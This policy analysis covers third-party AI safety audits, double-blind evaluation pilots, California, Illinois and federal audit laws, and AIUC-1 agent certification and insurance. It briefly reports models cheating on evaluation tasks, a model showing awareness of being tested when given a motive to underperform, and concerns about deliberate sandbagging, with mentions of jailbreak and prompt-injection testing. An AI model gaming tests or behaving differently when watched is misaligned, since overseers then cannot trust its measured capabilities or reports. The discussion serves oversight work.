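An audit may include dozens of tests, and each can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, because the right setup depends on the claim.

An evaluation's results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. To measure what a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and budget that a skilled user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same, even if neither model performs at its best. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as strongly as a realistic opponent could. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that applied one successful attack to every malicious hacking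 request OpenAI had supplied.

In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested, so evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

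OpenAI wants evaluators to report the tasks, the model version, its tools and safeguards, the harness and the budget. It also wants them to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, unsolvable tasks, questions that had leaked into the training data, and deliberate underperformance. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* connects these disclosures to OpenAI's work on common standards.

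This is good advice, and evaluators who follow it will often find OpenAI's models more dangerous than they otherwise would. But it comes from a company they assess, and it mostly concerns the evaluators' duties. It doesn't set a minimum time for testing or give evaluators a right to publish. It also doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which several of OpenAI's embedded assessors are there to study.

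### Testing a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions

Leaked questions are a particular problem for outside evaluators because they usually test a proprietary model by sending questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle read them and train later models on them. Developers could give evaluators the weights instead, but hardly any would take that risk.

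On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that hid the evaluators' questions from Google and the weights of Google's model from the evaluators (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI went first, using reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to self-harm. MLCommons, the benchmarking organization behind AILuminate, had never released these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions, which aimed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided the software and gives its account in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

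The tests ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Google and the evaluator each submitted code, and the enclave would run only what both had approved. The hardware then produced cryptographic proof that it was running that code. (Engineers call this attestation, but it is unrelated to the formal statements that OpenAI makes to its assessors.) The encrypted questions and weights entered the enclave only after that. AVERI alone could decrypt the answers from its run, and it graded them itself.

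The hard part was getting each side to approve code it was not allowed to read. Google's software for running its models contains trade secrets, but hidden code might copy the questions and send them out. According to MINT Research's summary of the project's technical report, the designers let each side black out secret passages, but those passages could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could reach the network.

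The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that some of Google's software would remain uninspected, because rewriting all of it to fit the scheme would have taken too much work. Google's own services also sign and check the proof that the hardware produces. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though stealing the questions would probably have taken a deliberate effort.

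The Google pilot was new because it used a commercial model and confidential questions, but others had tried the idea before. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran a similar test with an old public model and five rows of a public dataset, so neither risked exposing confidential information. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues also built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, for audits in which the developer and auditor don't trust each other.

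The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest of its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to June 2025, so it was more than a year old, and "frontier class" somewhat overstates its capability. It fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. The project's next goal is to connect several machines securely. Computing costs should not be an obstacle, since the technical report puts the slowdown below 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

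AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Readers learned that the method works, but no safety score for Gemini became public.

Blind testing keeps the questions secret, which may make bad ones harder to catch. OpenAI warns that broken test problems are common, and a developer that can see neither the questions nor the answers can't point out unfair ones. A second evaluator would have to check the grading. The pilot used lists of written questions. Tests of agents may need the internet and many tools, so they would be much harder to run in an enclave designed to let nothing out.

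### Objections to a common standard

One doubt about a common audit standard is that AI safety may be too immature to measure. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but there is no accepted list of what a safe AI company must do. Brundage and colleagues agree that no sufficiently detailed criteria exist. They propose fixing the goals and letting the methods change, under a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. They also note that much of an audit does not depend on measuring risk, since auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it described or followed its own release rules. This argument is convincing for factual claims but less so for the claim people care about most, that the remaining risk is acceptable, because two competent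 auditors may still disagree about it.

There may also be too few auditors. Yearly AAL-2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord, at $1 million each, would cost less in total than AVERI raised for its launch, so the main shortage is of skill. Brundage and colleagues propose that large accounting or consulting firms subcontract to specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the result, and that academics receive training and accreditation. This would add staff fairly quickly, but it would also bring in more firms that, like Accenture, sell other services to developers. Brundage and colleagues want payment methods that make auditors less financially dependent on developers, and Brundage has since suggested pooled industry money or a rule that companies may pay for an auditor but not choose one. One of the main changes in Gujarat was to stop companies from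 choosing their auditors.

Outside evaluators also have little time to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives examples that include three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, two weeks for a later OpenAI model, and eight days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. An AAL-2 audit takes months and could not be done in that time, but it would not need to be, because an auditor of the whole company can begin long before a particular model is ready.

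A grade may also create false confidence, because customers who see "AAL-2" on a website could easily mistake it for a safety rating. Financial auditing has long had a similar problem, because the public expects an audit to rule out fraud and auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions and level, and they want certificates to lapse or drop a grade when the company makes an important change. But few customers will read the report. AAL-1 is the greatest worry, because Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Requiring anyone who quotes the level to include the conclusion ("AAL-2: monitoring inadequate") would help.

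The remaining objection is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its abilities by indicating that high scores might lead developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without that threat. The good result might therefore mean that the model is honest, or only that it suspected it was being tested.

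Blind testing does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, since it can recognize the style of a test without having seen the questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine models' internals for signs of deliberate underperformance from AAL-2 upward, and that at the higher levels they also monitor how models behave in real use. A model has less reason to change its behavior for auditors during ordinary work, so records of real use are probably better evidence. But these records exist only for models already in use, and reading a model's internals reliably is still a research problem. For a new model, auditors at any level would have to state how much their conclusion depends on its behavior in tests.

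## Laws and pledges on outside audits

The outside assessors described so far had access because developers granted it. On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws intended to make such assessors a recognized profession, though neither requires developers to hire an assessor. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated skill in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

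An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, because it would have protected certified products from almost all lawsuits over injuries and damage. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, weakened that protection in 2025 and removed it in January 2026.

### What the two laws require

California's Government Operations Agency will choose the IVOs. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements, and to develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

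The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and explain its methods. It must also consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

SB 813 doesn't limit IVOs to particular dangers. One might test chatbots for harm to children while another tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The law doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. It also gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's models, records or staff, so their access will still depend on contracts like those METR and Apollo negotiated.

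AB 1405 regulates a narrower activity, the "covered AI audit," which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering with the agency. The category probably includes checks on whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, because a 2025 California law requires such developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

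CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the independence rules for registered auditors:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the company.
- A person working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
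- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for what is being audited.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them join immediately, and the hope of such a job might make an auditor more lenient.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the field. The profession has long experience with conflicts of interest but much less experience with AI.

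The first rule might well disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, since Accenture helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. But the rule applies only to covered AI audits, which probably do not include Accenture's red-teaming and alignment assessments unless state law comes to require them. A developer could therefore keep using an evaluator for most safety work even if California would not accept that evaluator as an auditor.

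Under California's law, a registered auditor must give the company a report with the audit's scope and results, suggested remedies for any deficiencies, and a description of what the auditor could not examine. Apollo negotiated a similar right to disclose gaps in its work at OpenAI, but it can disclose them publicly, while the law requires only a report to the company. IVOs must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, but those reports cover their methods, governance and funding, not their findings at any developer. A bank that wants to buy an AI system will be able to look up an auditor's registration and methods, but not whether the system passed its audit.

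The state does gain some power over auditors. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditing firm may not punish an employee who does so. The agency can remove a firm from the register and refer it to the attorney general. These measures should help most against auditors who invent results, as in Gujarat, because their colleagues would often know.

### Why California started with the auditors

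*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that in July 2026 California still had no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system, although legislators had tried several times to require one. One draft of the 2025 law on safety frameworks would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law left this out. Legislators also removed a similar requirement from a bill on companion chatbots before passing it.

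Business groups had objected that there were no agreed procedures for AI audits, no rules of conduct for auditors, and not enough resources for such complex work. The committee's staff took these objections seriously and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards they must follow, and who holds them to account.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. Starting this way makes sense, because requiring audits before there are competent auditors would probably produce superficial paperwork. But few firms will train auditors if they may never have customers. The register doesn't open until 2029, and developers' systems are changing rapidly in the meantime.

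### The liability shield and its removal

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. By late March 2025, McNerney had replaced the whole text with a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," the forerunners of IVOs. The attorney general would designate these organizations to certify AI models and applications.

Lawyers at Pillsbury called the main benefit to developers a "certification shield." This affirmative defense would have let a developer defeat a claim by proving only that its product was certified when the injury happened, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

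The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it would have covered companies that used a certified product as well as the developer. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. If the software was certified, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The certifier could lose its designation, but that would not compensate the family.

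McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. Under the new terms, described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless an injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Companies that merely used the product would get no protection. The presumption would help developers much less than it may sound, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

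The bill did not pass in 2025. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored it, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a revised version would offer a different type of legal protection. But the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the draft of January 5, 2026 offered no legal protection. In July, McNerney agreed to add the clause on lawsuits that is now law.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the private bodies | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
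|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care until evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | No special effect |
| July 2026, as amended | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Relevant, but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant, but not conclusive |

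Under the final law, a court may consider a developer's audit but can still find that the developer was careless. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a developer liable. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards. The final clause is close to their position. Consumer groups were prominent among the bill's opponents in 2025, but by July 2026 only business groups were still registered as opponents.

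An audit could also help someone who sues a developer. Suppose an auditor warns a developer that its filter fails in long conversations, the developer does nothing, and someone is hurt because of that failure. If the injured person can obtain the audit report, it may be the best evidence in the case. Developers that commission audits therefore have a strong reason to fix what the auditors find, but company lawyers also have a reason to advise against voluntary audits.

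### How a certificate can replace accountability

A liability shield weakens a developer's reason to take care. Suppose a hypothetical product has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage for which a court would hold the developer liable. Without a shield, extra monitoring that halved that chance would save the developer $5 million a year in expected damages, so it would be worth buying at a cost of $4 million a year.

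If a certificate blocked every claim, the monitoring would save the developer nothing in damages. Even if the certificate blocked only 30% of claims, the saving would fall to $3.5 million, and a company that considered only money would drop the monitoring. The public would then face twice the risk from a product that still had an official certificate.

The certifier could prevent this by making the monitoring a condition of the certificate. A liability shield therefore lets the certifier, rather than the courts, decide how much care is enough, and the developer no longer has a financial reason to do anything the certifier hasn't thought of. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a developer's own staff will often notice a new danger months before any outside body writes a rule about it. The Judiciary Committee's staff similarly argued that companies using certified products would have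 a reason not to look for dangers at all, since only intentional misconduct would count against them.

Supporters saw the protection as a reward for extra care. Certification would be voluntary and would require developers to meet a higher standard than the law already did. A company might reasonably refuse to open its records and pay for tests if it got nothing in return. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Mansbach, a Fathom representative, listed legal clarity among the benefits of Fathom's plan. Such clarity would help developers because frontier AI has no settled standard of care, so they can't easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

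The bargain would be worth making if certifiers reliably demanded more care than the threat of lawsuits does. TÜV's record at PIP shows how badly a certifier can misjudge the company it certifies, and patients in that case could at least sue. (Fathom also told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers, so it stood to gain from its own bill.)

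Removing the shield left developers with little reward for joining the voluntary scheme. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the January draft "lacks clear incentives," according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). That description is accurate, though TechNet was not asking for the shield back, since it had opposed the bill with the shield too. Developers may still want an IVO's assessment to reassure customers, and the Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that such trust might be reward enough. That will depend largely on whether big customers, including the state, start asking for an assessment.

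### Regulatory markets

The idea behind independent verification organizations (IVOs) comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets." The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. These regulators compete on price and method, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The government holds the regulators responsible for results and can revoke their licenses.

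*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI both published, sets out the reasoning for using private verifiers. Legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their standards.

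Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, proposed a voluntary version. As *Liability for misuse of models* summarizes it, developers could choose to meet the standards of a licensed private body and would then be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The change from compulsory to voluntary matters because a government that requires oversight doesn't have to offer developers legal protection to get them to participate.

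Critics of both versions expect developers to shop for lenient verifiers. If two IVOs charge the same and one is easier to satisfy, a developer under pressure to release a model will prefer the easier one. The stricter IVO must then relax its standards or lose business. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned of a "race to the bottom," and the AI Frontiers essay makes the same objection to the main American proposals. The ordinary audit market in Gujarat is a severe example of this problem.

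Hadfield's scheme addresses this by having the government withdraw the license of any regulator that gets bad results. This works best when bad results are frequent and easy to see. An inspector can measure wastewater several times a year, but AI catastrophes should be rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under a strict verifier and 3% under a lenient one. The lenient verifier would still have about an 86% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 95% for the strict one. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records, and revoking the license after a disaster would be too late.

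The state would therefore have to judge how verifiers work as well as what happens afterward. The 2025 amendments to SB 813 would have made certifying bodies disclose their donors and their income from certification. The final law forbids fees that depend on results and tells the agency to look for conflicts of interest. These rules stop the crudest forms of bribery, but verifiers still have a reason to please a developer that can switch to another verifier next year. To remove that pressure, the state could copy the Gujarat reform and assign verifiers at random within each specialty. Re-checking a sample of each verifier's tests would be cheaper but would still let developers choose their verifiers.

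### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with insurers assessing how dangerous each developer is. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer to be safe would lose its own money. The essay counts SB 813 as a failed bill, but only the version with the liability shield failed.

Suppose each developer had to carry an insurance policy that pays up to $1 billion. An insurer that puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% would need a premium of at least $10 million a year to break even. If it charges $10 million and the true chance is 3%, it will lose an average of $20 million a year. Developers could still shop for the lowest price, but an insurer that wins customers by ignoring danger will eventually go out of business, while a lenient certifier that makes the same mistake keeps its fee.

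Insurance would also leave some money for victims if the developer went bankrupt, which the women with PIP implants badly needed. And insurers may do more for safety than their customers would do alone. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbors as well. The owner ignores most of that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does not. By the same logic, an insurer of several AI developers would gain from passing a good safeguard from one to the others. (The LawAI author works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance.)

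*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how they manage those models, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers already sell voluntary cover for AI agents, but the risk of a frontier developer is much harder to price because there are few past losses to learn from.

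Insurers also have no reason to care about damage beyond the policy's limit. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer will treat it the same as a $1 billion disaster. A law could raise the required cover, but above some amount no insurer could afford to provide it.

Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* acknowledges that insurance depends on liability, because insurers can't price AI risk unless the law makes someone responsible for harm. The 2025 liability shield would have undermined compulsory insurance by removing most of the claims insurers would cover.

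Insurance and verification would probably work better together. CSIS recommends that the government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could give insurers the information they lack. If the insurer chose and paid the IVO, the IVO would be working for the company that loses money when an assessment is too generous. That would address the conflict of interest created when developers hire their own verifiers more directly than California's rules do, at least for losses the policy covers.

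### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signaled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and from 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

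The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. It must also describe the audit's method and any conflicts of interest among those who carried it out. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can see the reports, and the developer must publish a summary.

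These terms improve on California's. A developer can't avoid the audit by not asking for one, so careful companies no longer take on an expense that careless rivals avoid. Illinois also doesn't need to offer developers legal protection in exchange for being audited. Officials with legal powers will learn of serious failures, whereas METR's team at Anthropic can only publish its findings.

As with any compliance review, though, a company with an undemanding framework can easily pass the audit. That may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though they also have an interest in making their rivals follow similar rules. Developers will still choose and pay their auditors. Illinois requires auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest, but given the findings from Gujarat, disclosure alone is unlikely to keep them strict.

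### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit.

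The promise of an outside auditor added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had pledged two weeks earlier to let evaluators work inside the company. It could matter more for the other signatories, which had made less detailed commitments. But unless the companies agree on a minimum depth for the audits, a company could keep its promise with a few weeks of work at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

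The accord isn't legally binding, though it may be standing in for regulation for now, as NPR suggested. It doesn't apply to companies that didn't sign it, and a signatory can break its promise by dismissing its auditor without violating any rule. Even Fathom argues that only government can set a minimum that applies to everyone.

So far there is little sign that the accord has displaced regulation. California had already signed its two laws, Illinois had passed its bill, and members of Congress had introduced a federal one. The accord undid none of these. The greater danger is that Congress will feel less need to act, since lawmakers who dislike regulation can now say that the companies already have auditors. If they delay a law for that reason and the voluntary audits turn out to be shallow, the accord will have done harm by taking the place of regulation. But OpenAI presented its embedded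 assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, so the pledge may have encouraged some real work.

### Bills in Congress and the question of state law

The federal proposals are closer to Illinois's approach than to California's. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly analysis, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. The IVO would assess whether the company complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. A company could therefore fail because its framework was too weak, which an audit of compliance alone would not detect.

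A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would share its name with the existing body that tested ChatGPT Agent, would license the IVOs, receive their findings, and suspend those that broke the rules. It could also refer developers to the attorney general. Developers would still pick their IVO, but the center would see every report and could question an IVO that approved companies others had criticized. This would make it harder for IVOs to win business by being lenient, provided the center has enough experts to read the reports properly.

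Trahan and Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It keeps the main requirement that the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification. The bill had not become law by September 9, when Newsom signed California's bills and urged the federal government to write national rules. OpenAI said the same day that it would prefer a federal requirement for assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

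Anthropic proposed its own plan in June, under which evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether any redactions were justified. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish any concerns, including about how the developer had treated them. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, which would give an auditor's findings far more weight than publication alone.

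States have taken different approaches. Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot in the spring of 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to the AI Frontiers essay, their certificates will help companies in court but won't protect them completely. Connecticut's law preceded California's, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the first in the nation. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April (Fathom, 2026), and Ohio legislators have their own proposal. TechNet complains that developers will face conflicting sets of best practices, which is a fair objection to compulsory state standards but a weak one to voluntary schemes.

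A single federal requirement would resolve TechNet's complaint if it overrode state law. But if Congress canceled Illinois's audits before the federal center had licensed any IVOs, the largest developers might have no mandatory audit for a year or more. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state requirements in force until the first federal audits were complete. It could also set only a minimum and let states require more, though developers would then still face several sets of rules.

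## Certificates, identity credentials and insurance for deployed AI agents

An audit of a frontier developer, such as Illinois will require, reveals little about what happens after another company builds the model into a product. Suppose an airline builds a customer service agent on a frontier model. The airline writes the agent's instructions, connects it to the booking and refund systems, and decides which payments need a person's approval. The developer tested the model but has never seen the refund system.

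Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, based on interviews with people who use or assess AI in business, reports that developers mostly cannot see which workflows their models are part of, which decisions the models inform, or whom they affect. Dave Garland, an investor quoted there, complains that vendors rely on the reputation of the underlying model to vouch for their own products. He compares this to calling a car with a faulty steering wheel safe because its engine is reliable.

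If the airline's requests pass through the developer's servers, the developer can scan the text for misuse. It may see that the agent asked for a $400 refund, but not whether the refund system paid the right person. It sees even less when agents built on different companies' models interact. In AISI's hacking exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and neither developer's records would have shown the whole episode.

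### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that wants to certify, audit and insure AI agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). One of its founders came from Anthropic, and another had been METR's chief operating officer (TecnoAndroid, *AIUC-1*).

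Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to an agent rather than to a whole company or a bare model. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of them. A company must have an alert system that sends high-risk outputs to a person for review, and a way for users to give feedback and intervene while the agent is running. It must also have third parties test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, including bias, deception and bad advice on high-risk subjects.

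AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm gathers evidence and writes a report. Schellman (2026), a cybersecurity auditor, became the first accredited firm in February. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November, says auditors review the agent's code, configuration and logs from actual use. AIUC's tests include thousands of attempts, modeled on real incidents, to make the agent invent facts, leak data, use tools unsafely or obey prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent reads. According to TecnoAndroid, AI also runs and analyzes the tests, but people make the final check.

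According to Cabahu, the review of a company's controls is annual and the technical tests happen at least once a quarter. This improves on the one-off assessments that most frontier models have received, but an agent's owner can change its instructions or tools the day after a test, and AIUC may then not test the new version for up to three months. Schellman, Sensiba and KPMG do not explain in their announcements what happens to a certificate after a failed retest.

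Most holders of AIUC-1 certificates build products on models that other companies train. They include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable (KPMG, 2026). In August KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to get a certificate, which covers only its aIQ Capture platform. So far AIUC-1 seems to complement frontier developers' work. A developer can hardly use these certificates as a reason to test its own models less, because they concern parts of the product that it never tested.

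### How much the tests prove

KPMG's platform went through more than 900 technical tests, and voice agents from the audio company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulations. KPMG published the number of tests but not how many its platform failed.

If an agent passed all 900 tests, and the tests were a random sample of real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 300, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Over 100,000 tasks a year, it could then fail more than 300 times. If it had passed 5,000 tests instead, the upper limit would be about 60 failures a year.

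AIUC's tests are meant to be harder than ordinary work, not a random sample of it, so the real failure rate on familiar problems is probably lower than these limits. That reasoning doesn't apply to situations the testers didn't think of, such as an unusual combination of refund rules at the airline.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent," so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. An airline could certify an agent that only answers questions, then display the badge next to one that also issues refunds. Vendors can also meet some controls on safety and social effects with paperwork alone. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask exactly which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and see the latest quarterly results. This is sensible, but buyers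 need to understand the subject to do it, and a certificate is supposed to spare them some of the work of evaluating an agent.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps in their policies and technology before it runs the tests, while Schellman acts only as an assessor. California's new law forbids registered auditors from auditing their own work, and AIUC's help with preparation raises a similar problem, whether or not that law would cover it.

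The vendor chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. AIUC can watch auditors work, which gives it some control that the Gujarat regulator mostly lacked in practice. Before receiving full accreditation, the auditor Sensiba had to complete a "witness audit" of Cresta, a customer service company, under AIUC's scrutiny. But an auditor that depends on AIUC for accreditation also has reason not to embarrass it.

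Other participants also have overlapping roles. KPMG is joining the consortium of security executives that helps shape the standard, and its announcement with AIUC mentions a possible wider relationship in assurance work. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, holds a certificate for its own agents and says its platform supports AIUC-1 audits (Fieldguide, 2026). These overlaps don't show that anyone passed unfairly. In a young field, the people who know enough to write a standard will often also use it.

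In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in a combined offering (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It adds AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the AICPA's established examination of how service companies protect data and run their systems (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Zeltser had noted that AIUC-1 was a standard only by AIUC's own account, and the scheme now has a sponsor with more authority than a startup. Whether the scheme also becomes more independent depends on whether AIUC separates responsibility for the testing, the certificates and the insurance.

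### What an insurer gains from accurate tests

AIUC's founders answer the charge of a conflict of interest by pointing to their insurance business, since a careless certificate could cost them money. The argument is sound, though limited. Suppose two customer service agents look alike, but one causes $20,000 in claims a year and the other $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each owner $60,000. The owner of the safer agent will probably decline, and the insurer will lose $40,000 a year on the other. Good tests let the insurer set each owner's price according to the risk, or refuse to cover the worse agent until its owner has fixed it.

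The first policy tied to AIUC-1 appeared in February 2026. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), simulations gave insurers a risk profile of ElevenLabs' voice agents. Insurers then offered a policy whose coverage includes an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

The announcement says that "leading insurers" offer the cover, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* also reports AIUC's claim that established insurers back its policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, a bad certificate would hurt AIUC mainly later, when the insurers noticed their losses and stopped working with it. Until then, AIUC would earn more by issuing more certificates. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC published what share of each loss it pays itself.

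Insurers have too little claims history to price the risk of AI agents accurately. If 100 certified agents ran for a year without a claim, the true yearly claim rate could still be as high as about 3%, so an insurer could not tell whether to charge for a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 33. Insurance Times reports that Testudo, an insurance startup, tries to fill this gap with data on lawsuits. Lawsuits are better evidence of what harm costs than simulations are, but they arrive late and leave out people who were harmed and never sued.

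S&P Global reports that three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims arising from AI. Many older policies don't mention AI, so a company may learn only after an accident whether it is covered.

The losses could also be too large. AIUC announced policies of up to $50 million, and Armilla, another insurer of AI, offers up to $25 million. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, which is 30 times AIUC's limit. (That was a claim about training data, not about an agent's conduct, but it shows how large a claim over AI can become.)

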